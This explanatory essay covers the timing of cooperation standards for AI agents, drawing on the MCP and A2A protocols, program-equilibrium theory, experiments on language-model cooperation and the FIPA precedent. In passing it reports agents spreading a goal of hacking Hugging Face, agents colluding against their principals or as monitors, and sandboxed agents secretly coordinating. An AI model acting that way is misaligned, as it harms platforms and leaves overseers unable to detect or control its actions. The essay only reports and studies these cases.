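# When to set cooperation standards for AI agents: early with little knowledge, or late against entrenched practice

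## What a cooperation standard for AI agents is and why its timing is hard

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on behalf of a person or organization, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. An agent arranging a trip, for example, may search for flights, check them against its user's calendar, pay for a ticket and file the receipt, using outside software at each step. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

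At first, developers built agents to work alone. Increasingly, agents encounter other agents in their work, some of which come from other companies and act for people whose interests differ from their own users'. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, give the example of a travel agent that checks dates with a calendar agent, has a payment agent handle the transaction, and clears the trip with a policy agent that enforces an organization's rules. No human needs to step in.

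A cooperation standard is a set of shared rules for how AI agents from different developers identify each other, make and keep agreements, bargain, and respond to breaches. Within one company, getting agents to cooperate is mostly an engineering problem. Between companies, it raises questions that people normally settle with contracts, trade custom and courts. For example, developers would need to decide what counts as accepting an offer, whether an agent may withdraw from a deal when a better one turns up, and what happens if it does. They could agree on a standard soon, while few systems depend on any particular way of doing things, but they would know little about how capable agents treat one another. If they wait, they will know more, but they will also have to displace whatever practice has developed by then.

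### Message formats and rules of conduct

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages between systems. It lets two programs understand each other but, like a common language, doesn't stop them from cheating each other. Protocols seldom need a formal decision to take hold. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare agent protocols with those of the early internet and point out that informal proposals often become de facto standards, which are specifications that become the norm through adoption, once enough users and developers take them up.

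The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A tool is software with well-defined inputs and outputs, such as a calculator, a weather service or a company database. Before MCP, according to Bucknall and colleagues, each pairing of an agent with a tool might need its own way of connecting, so ten agents and a hundred tools could require a thousand connections. Under MCP, the tool's owner runs a small program, called a server, that describes what the tool does and what input it takes. The agent reads the description, sends a request in the standard form and gets back a structured result. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all back the protocol, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The design leaves little room for bargaining,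 which a tool such as a calculator doesn't need.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google launched it with other technology companies in April 2025, and according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An agent that offers services under A2A publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable document with its name, provider, skills, network address and login requirements. Another agent finds the card, picks a skill and sends a message. The receiving agent either replies at once or opens a task that moves through fixed states: submitted, working, possibly a pause for more input or authorization, and finally completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The project's developers recommend MCP for tools and A2A for agents. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the division with a car repair shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to run a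 diagnostic scanner and raise the lifting platform, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock.

Suppose the supplier's agent replies that it will hold the part until noon, then sells it to someone else at eleven. A2A delivered the promise, but the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in its text for version 1.0, contains nothing on bargaining over terms, binding commitments or breach. It uses the word "negotiate" only for matters such as file formats, protocol versions, the storage of messages and permission to take some action within a task. An agent may reject a task on receiving it, or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed", and the specification attaches no penalty to doing so. Nor does the specification guarantee a record of the promise, because the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep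 in the task's history. The supplier's agent may therefore discard the message in which it made the promise.

The specification goes further on identity: a provider can sign its Agent Card cryptographically so that other agents can check that the card is genuine and unaltered. Developers can also write extensions to the protocol, and an agent can require anyone who deals with it to use a given extension, so a rule about commitments could be added that way. Leaving such rules out of the core protocol was defensible, because A2A treats agents as ordinary business software, and two firms that already have a contract can let it govern what their agents owe each other. Agents that meet without a contract have no such rules unless an extension supplies them.

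Other protocols probably share the gap. Sharma and colleagues compared eight of them on agent identity, communication, discovery of other agents, memory management and ability to work with rival protocols. All eight failed to work with rival protocols. The comparison did not cover bargaining or breach, but that is only weak evidence of the gap, since its subject was connecting agents rather than getting them to keep their commitments.

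### Two sound rules that fail together

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a small model from game theory, shows how things can go wrong even if each developer gives its agents a sensible rule of its own. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, with player A's first, come from Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

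| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

In a "program game", each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. Oesterheld credits this setup to Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, with forerunners in the 1980s. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

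The oldest program that achieves cooperation this way, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But requiring identical code is too strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if a copy's code contains one extra harmless comment, the original will defect against it. Barasz and colleagues liken a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

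They therefore studied a more tolerant program, FairBot. Whatever its opponent's code looks like, FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's choice, which seems circular. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". From the axioms one can show that if a proof of P exists, then P is true, because each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system of axioms proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So both programs find the proof, cooperate, and earn 3 each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that the argument still holds when FairBot can search only proofs below some maximum length, provided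 the limit is high enough. Researchers have since verified cooperation proofs of this kind by computer.

When CliqueBot is paired with FairBot, it compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. FairBot searches for a proof that CliqueBot will cooperate. Because CliqueBot defects, no such proof exists (as long as the axioms prove only true things), so FairBot defects too. Each earns 1, although both designers wanted cooperation and each program gets it from its own kind. Neither program made a mistake in the encounter, since FairBot would have earned 0 by cooperating.

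| | B submits CliqueBot | B submits FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| A submits CliqueBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A submits FairBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once the players are choosing between these two programs, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. People often solve such problems with a convention, a regular way of acting that each party follows because the others do, without anyone ordering it.

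Which convention wins may have little to do with merit. Suppose a share p of all agents run identical copies of CliqueBot, the rest run FairBot, and agents meet at random. A CliqueBot then earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, while a FairBot earns 3 − 2p. If 90 percent of agents run CliqueBot, a CliqueBot earns 2.8 and a FairBot earns 1.2. FairBot is arguably the better rule, since it tolerates differences in code, yet a developer who switched to it alone would lose more than half of its earnings. This is an example of what economists call a network effect, the gain a user gets from others using the same standard. Here it favors whichever rule more than half of the agents use, regardless of how that rule became common.

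Agents can avoid mutual defection without all running the same program. Oesterheld proves that FairBot and three other flexible programs can all cooperate with one another, even though they work quite differently, but their parameters have to be compatible. One of the four cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Another, PrudentBot, is designed not to cooperate with programs that would cooperate even with a constant defector. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect, with probability at least θ, against a program that always defects. Suppose one developer sets ε at 0.1 and another sets θ at 0.95. The copying program defects against a constant defector only 90 percent of the time, so PrudentBot defects against it. The copying program then copies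 that defection nine times out of ten, and PrudentBot earns 1.3 on average and the copying program 0.9, when they could have had 3 each. With θ at 0.9 or below, they would have cooperated. One line in a shared standard could prevent this mismatch, which can otherwise occur even when each developer picks a reasonable number.

The model leaves out a great deal. FairBot has to read its opponent's code and prove things about it, whereas A2A's designers assume that agents are opaque to one another and need not reveal their plans or internal workings. No one today can take a large language model's parameters and prove what it will do in a negotiation. Levine treats the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept and warns that agents able to inspect one another's workings might also collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect. More cooperation among agents is therefore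 not good in itself, and the drafters of a standard would have to decide whom that cooperation should benefit. The mismatch can still arise between opaque agents. If one agent treats a late delivery as a breach and retaliates, while its counterpart treats lateness as normal and retaliation as the breach, they will end up punishing each other even though both meant to cooperate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

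Given the case for a shared rule, developers still have to decide when to agree on it. The classic statement of the difficulty is in David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which is about how societies can steer new technologies in general. Early on, societies face an information problem, because a technology's effects are hard to predict until it has been extensively developed and is widely used. By then they face a power problem, because the technology is entrenched, and controlling or changing it is difficult, slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies the dilemma to AI regulation and quotes Collingridge's observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

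The information problem for AI agents is partly that we don't know which rules to write. Levine recalls the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. A committee drafting rules of conduct a year earlier would have had little reason to cover goals that pass from agent to agent, and would more likely have written about payment terms. Episodes like this give waiting an option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when information that could change it is still to come.

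The power problem takes a different form for standards than for the governments Collingridge had in mind, because nobody has to accept MCP or A2A. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, since third parties are free to deviate from the specification. Change is hard because of the installed base, meaning the systems developers have already built to an existing standard or practice, and the switching cost, meaning what a user must spend or give up to move to another. Entrenchment means that a practice becomes harder to change over time. It can set in even when every developer would prefer the new rule, because the first to switch is like the lone FairBot among CliqueBots. Bucknall and colleagues find the same obstacle in the history of internet security, where a safer protocol could bring each adopter almost no benefit until the others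 adopted it too. A2A already shows a small sign of an installed base, since version 1.0 requires agents to read any request without a version label as one written for version 0.3.

A similar dilemma appears in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI that a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared when a risk arrives quickly. The difficulty of acting early is Collingridge's information problem again, but waiting is harmful here mainly because AI progresses quickly, whereas in Collingridge's dilemma it is harmful mainly because practice becomes entrenched. Having a finished draft of a cooperation standard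 ready may help when AI progresses quickly, but it does nothing to prevent entrenchment, because only adoption changes what developers build on.

Collingridge thought his dilemma could be managed. As Eguiluz and colleagues note, he favored forms of control that adapt to new evidence and technologies that stay easy to correct.

### What "early" and "late" mean for agents

Companies already run AI agents, and the first widely adopted protocol dates from 2024, so it is too late to set standards before agents exist. The useful distinction, which comes from economics, is whether people agree on one standard before anyone has tried the alternatives or after rival practices have been tried. Economists call the first early, or ex ante, standardization and the second late, or ex post, standardization.

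By that measure, some parts of the agent business are further along than others. It is no longer early for connecting agents to tools, because MCP is the common practice and any competitor would have to displace it. There has been some rivalry among protocols for messages between agents, and one of them, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, has since merged into A2A. There is little settled practice on bargaining, commitment and breach, at least in the protocols developers have published, so a standard that developers adopted now would count as early. It is hard to tell how long that will last, because conventions can form without anyone announcing them. If most sellers' agents come to treat an unanswered offer as lapsed after a minute, buyers' agents will adjust, and the one-minute limit will become a rule without anyone writing it down.

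The agents are also changing, and more capable ones are still to come. A standard based on years of dealings among present-day agents would arrive after their practices were entrenched, but before developers knew much about how their successors behave. Waiting may therefore never solve the information problem, because developers would be learning about agents that are about to be replaced. For example, a rule on bluffing that works because current agents bluff badly would need rewriting once agents got better at it.

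## What waiting teaches about agent behavior and how long the lessons last

Developers who delay agreeing on a cooperation standard hope to learn something by waiting. Some knowledge will come with time alone, because mathematicians keep proving theorems about games and AI companies keep releasing models that anyone can test. Other knowledge comes only from having agents from different developers work together. Some findings of either kind stop being true when a developer replaces the model an agent runs on, which can happen several times a year.

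A theorem will be as useful to a drafting committee in ten years as it is today, but a measurement of how often a certain model defects may be out of date before the committee votes. Waiting to learn how agents behave together is the most awkward case, because the deployments that reveal this behavior also add to the installed base that a late standard would have to displace.

### Theorems, and whether agents can use them

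Theorems about program games are the most durable knowledge available. Two FairBots that can search through long enough proofs will cooperate even if different companies' models wrote their code in different ways, and this will stay true whatever models come later. Researchers are still proving new results. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when a FairBot with limited proof length meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

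Agents can rarely read each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that learn only partial information about an opponent, such as its model family. A program that learns nothing faces the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where it does better by defecting. In their experiments, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other. They treat this result as a warning, because the cooperation that concerns them is collusion between AI systems meant to check one another.

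Theorems can also show a committee that a rule is bad before anyone deploys an agent that follows it. Oesterheld's copying program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. With two players, each simulation starts fewer than one new simulation on average, so the process ends. The 2024 paper *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that this fails with three players. Each program then simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, and the simulations multiply.

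Theorems don't establish whether real agents can do what the proofs require, and the answer has changed over time. In 2013, programmers held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Twelve years later, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they also replaced nearly every other name in the code with random characters. An agent that misreads about one program in eight can't replace FairBot's proofs, but a committee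 that had ruled out code-reading in 2013 would have been wrong about what agents could later do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous program. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and afterward relied mainly on how the opponents had behaved. The researchers also simulated a population in which higher-earning types of agent became more common, and found that transparency alone didn't guarantee that honest agents would win. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest cooperators or deceivers could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximized their score drove out both.

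### What shows only when agents work together

Testing agents one at a time misses some failures. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve, first alone and then in pairs. In pairs, each agent saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two had to talk and agree on every move. Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, even with the information split over two maps, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

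A small mismatch caused one failure. Two agents running on the model Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other the column. Neither noticed initially because the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), read the same in either order. Scores also depended on which agent opened the conversation. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together (1 is a complete solution) when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 imitated its partner's vaguer style.

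Davidson and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to communicate flexibly, since no protocol can cover every situation and nobody can force independent parties to follow one. This is a reasonable argument against a standard that scripts whole conversations, but a weaker one against small rules. A rule to give the row first would have prevented the coordinate mix-up, and agents could adopt it voluntarily because both sides gain.

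Later work suggests that the gap persists but can shrink. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested 11 models on 32 tasks that a single agent with all the information could usually solve. They measured the loss from working in pairs as the solo score minus the paired score. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Failed pairs tended to state facts that neither agent had seen, leave questions unasked, fail to combine their information, or accept an answer without checking it. Instructions against these four habits closed a substantial part of the gap without retraining.

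Two months later, *TeamGym* (2026) still reported substantial gaps in all four domains it covered, and *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes current agents as unreliable at combining what each privately knows. In 2025, a committee could safely assume that skill at solo tasks wouldn't fully carry over to teamwork, but it could not have put a number on the loss.

Another effect appears only between agents, so testing a single model would not reveal it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tests all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in four games, and finds that two models cooperate more when they are similar. Results about pairs also take a lot of testing to keep current. If one developer replaces its model, 23 of the 276 pairings need retesting, and a marketplace with hundreds of models would have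 tens of thousands of pairings.

### Did one generation predict the next?

The agents in the maze experiments had the same goal. When agents' goals conflict, their inclination to cooperate also matters. Researchers have measured this inclination in enough models to check whether older results predicted newer ones.

In early 2025, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models that answer at once with reasoning models, which first work through a problem in writing. One test was a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps its points or puts them into a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by free-riding, which means keeping its own points and sharing in what the others give. The table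 shows how often each model contributed in 100 one-round trials.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | the same with extended thinking: 93 |

Making GPT-4o itself reason had a similar effect. With a chain of fifteen reasoning steps, it contributed in only 33 percent of trials. Groups also earned less when their members reasoned. Over ten rounds, players in all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for players in all-GPT-4o groups.

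Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a game with punishment. Seven agents played 15 rounds, receiving 20 tokens in each. They chose between a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another member and a group without such penalties. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more, with 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one, although the share of free-riders also rose.

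By mid-2026, evidence had cast doubt on two predictions a committee might have made from these papers a year earlier: that agents would grow more selfish as reasoning models spread, and that the older kind of model would remain cooperative.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, each played once. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote.

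GPT-4o's results in the two studies are a reason for caution about all such numbers. It contributed in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's public goods trials but kept its points in about 80 percent of Tewolde and colleagues' trials. Both games return half of each contribution to the contributor, but one used groups of four and the other groups of three, and Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal and saw no free-riding from GPT-4o. Much of what looks like a model's character may therefore be a response to its instructions, which a company can change in an afternoon without replacing the model.

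The widest comparison across generations comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players could see the full history. Two product lines moved in opposite directions:

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
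| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% cooperation | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Each of these shifts took little more than a year. A rule that assumed OpenAI's small models were the cooperative ones would have been backwards by the end. Extrapolating the trend would also have been misleading, because GPT-5.4, a later and larger model, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. That figure is less certain because Affonso tested GPT-5.4 only against fixed strategies and only once in each setting, while the smaller models also played one another.

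All 25 models scored similarly on other traits, including coordination, where players gain by making matching choices, and thinking several steps ahead. Affonso's explanation is that models learn these skills from training text that all developers share, but get their willingness to cooperate from each company's own later training. If that is right, people writing standards can safely assume that agents will work out where their interests lie, but not that they will cooperate.

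*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. The researchers ran nearly the same experiment on three older models and their three successors. Each model played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. The models also learned the partner's reputation and saw its facial expression. To check the models' understanding, the researchers added a game in which cooperating is always best for the player. In that game, the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newer models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. The newer models had to explain every decision and the older ones mostly didn't, so the comparison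 isn't perfectly clean.

The newer models behaved differently from one another in the final round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in the last round of his games. A rule about how contracts should end therefore can't be based on one laboratory's description of what agents do, even for models of the same generation.

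### Incentives outlast dispositions

Rules that change which choices benefit an agent are less exposed to these swings. Besides running their dilemmas unmodified, Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each. In another, partners changed but players could see a partner's past conduct. A third let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, and a fourth let them sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

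Arithmetic shows why repeating the game can sustain cooperation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. With an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 5 × 2 = 10 points. One who defects at once expects 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining four, or 7 in total. The calculation holds for any player that tries to maximize its points, so it still applies if the model is replaced.

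Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this reasoning to their mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the mechanism can sustain that outcome among rational players, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past conduct go deep enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, and we can't predict from the theorem which mechanism real agents will manage to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first with all six models equally common and then after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

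| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories and those of their past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Some of these results will probably last longer than others. Changing the payoffs will probably keep changing how agents that pursue points behave, and selection made the mechanisms stronger. The ranking of the mechanisms is less likely to last. Reputation did badly partly because the models made poor use of long histories, and a later model may use them better. A committee in 2026 could be fairly confident that a standard should provide for enforceable contracts, but much less confident that it can leave out reputation.

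A repeat of an older experiment also suggests that incentives carry over between generations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used a 2025 procedure in which models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a long Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve simulated agents play these strategies, and the more successful attitudes spread until one takes over. With equal starting numbers and the standard prompt, the cooperative strategies took over in 49 percent of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 53 percent for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini.

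That stability shows which strategies succeed, not which ones a model would choose, because the models wrote each kind of strategy on request. Repeated play rewards reciprocity, whoever writes the code. But the outcome also depended on the starting mix. When eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive and moves sometimes went wrong by accident, aggression won most runs for all four newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study with hundreds of agents and a different way of spreading strategies, in which newer models made outcomes worse.

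### Ten doublings in one standards process

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years to go from first proposal to publication. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models' "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

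If that pace continued, the length of tasks agents can manage would double ten times in three years, a roughly thousandfold increase. A committee that started work when agents could manage one-hour tasks would publish its standard when they could manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Industry projects can move faster than ISO. A2A went from launch to version 1.0 in under two years, but task length would still double five times in 18 months.

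Time horizons don't measure honesty or willingness to cooperate, so this doesn't mean that agents will be a thousand times better or worse as partners. But it does suggest that rules designed around current agents' mistakes will quickly become outdated. For example, requiring agents to restate all the shared facts before closing a deal would address a failure that Sun and colleagues found in 2026, but may be unnecessary work for agents in 2029. A rule that a signed contract binds both sides would not become outdated in this way.

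Research takes time too, and models change quickly. Sun and colleagues' August 2026 paper included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By October, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and it found a new mixture of motives. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol acted roughly as if it wanted to maximize the two agents' combined credits, and would let either agent be shut down to raise the total. Information is worth waiting for only if it can still change the decision when it arrives, and a finding about one model's dispositions often can't. A committee would do better to settle early any questions that depend on incentives, and to measure dispositions just before it publishes, on the models then in use.

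### Learning sooner from simulations and sandboxes

Committees can see how agents interact before anyone deploys them. Researchers can run thousands of simulated encounters in days, and in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world, agents can use realistic tools without putting anyone's money at risk. Such trials are most useful for comparing rules. Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and games the same and changed only the mechanism, so they could attribute the difference between 7 and 80 percent to contracts. A committee could test two drafts of a rule on breach the same way, and repeat the test whenever a major model comes out.

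But a trial's design can hide the failures that matter. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game about averting a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, the disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability the players know. In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models paid in about 2 units per player per round, the equal share needed to reach 120, whenever there was any risk of disaster.

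This apparent cooperation was closer to a habit, since four of the five models also paid in when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. None of the five consistently chose the best response to scripted partners. In mixed groups the habit could be ruinous, which a test on copies of one model would not have shown. Suppose five players pay exactly 2 every round and the sixth does the same until the last round, when it pays nothing. The pool ends at 118. If the catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of striking, each of the five can expect to keep 2 units instead of 20, and the sixth only 2.2.

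Population size also mattered. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever model earned more, the model that contributed least did best in a population of one six-player group. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. A small pilot could therefore mislead a committee about which behavior will spread.

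Short trials have a similar problem. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one social dilemma, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it was shown one earlier round and 25 percent when it was shown 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 100 percent in that game but fell from 84 percent to under 2 percent in another. Business partners may deal with each other hundreds of times, so agents could pass a ten-round test and still stop cooperating later.

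Results from familiar games can mislead because models have read about those games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is common in training text. In many experiments, including the work by de Melo and colleagues, partners also follow a fixed script, whereas a real trading partner would look for weaknesses and adjust. Prompt wording can also affect the result. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate in a simulated market when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one side's gain needn't be the other's loss, but the researchers caution that the outcome depends on the prompt and the exact model.

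Agents in a sandbox may also break the conditions of the test. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. If researchers don't notice this, they may mistake coordinated behavior for the independent choices of many agents and draw the wrong lesson about a rule. Longer trials with larger and more varied populations would catch more of these problems, along with any conventions the agents develop among themselves, but they would give up part of the head start that makes simulation attractive.

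## How standards written too early fail

In the 1990s, researchers and telecom companies wrote communication standards for software agents that existed mostly in laboratories. Those agents were hand-written programs with no general grasp of language, and the standards rested on a theory of what future agents would be like. Drafters today can at least run trials on the kind of agent they are writing rules for, though the trials sometimes mislead them. Developers now use very little of the 1990s standards, which makes them the closest precedent for a cooperation standard written too early. The precedent is imperfect because the standards had other weaknesses besides their timing.

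### Messages as actions

The designers started from speech act theory, the idea in the philosophy of language that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer match, where a referee who calls a foul makes it a foul, while a fan who posts "foul" online only claims that it was one. A language for agents would therefore label each message with the act it performed, such as telling, asking or requesting.

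KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) was an early language for messages between agents. It came out of a program that the US Defense Department's research agency launched around 1990, according to Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025). In KQML, agent A could send agent B a message labeled "tell" with the content "raining". But KQML didn't formally define its labels, and, as *CBCL* (2026) points out, any community could agree to add new ones. KQML split into dialects, and by the late 1990s agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate with one another.

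The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a body of companies and universities founded in 1996, tried to prevent dialects by giving every message a precise logical definition. It started from a France Télécom submission, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which offered ARCOL, a language from the company's ARTIMIS system. France Télécom had designed ARCOL for an agent that helped one human user, not for agents of rival firms. FIPA also worked quickly. FIPA (1998) set out a yearly cycle in which a specification went from version 0.1 in April to version 1.0 in October, with field trials to validate it the following year.

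### What "inform" meant

The finished standard, which FIPA (2002) published as its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 kinds of message. Each has a precondition, which must hold before an agent may send the message, and an effect that the sender hopes to bring about. When agent i informs agent j of some proposition φ, they are:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

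Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j firmly believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

Suppose φ is "it is raining". Agent i may send the message only if it believes that it is raining and doesn't think that j already has a view on the matter. FIPA included the second condition because it held that an agent can't rationally try to bring about something that is already true. On receiving the message, j may conclude that i believes it is raining and wants j to believe it too. Whether j believes it depends on how much j trusts i.

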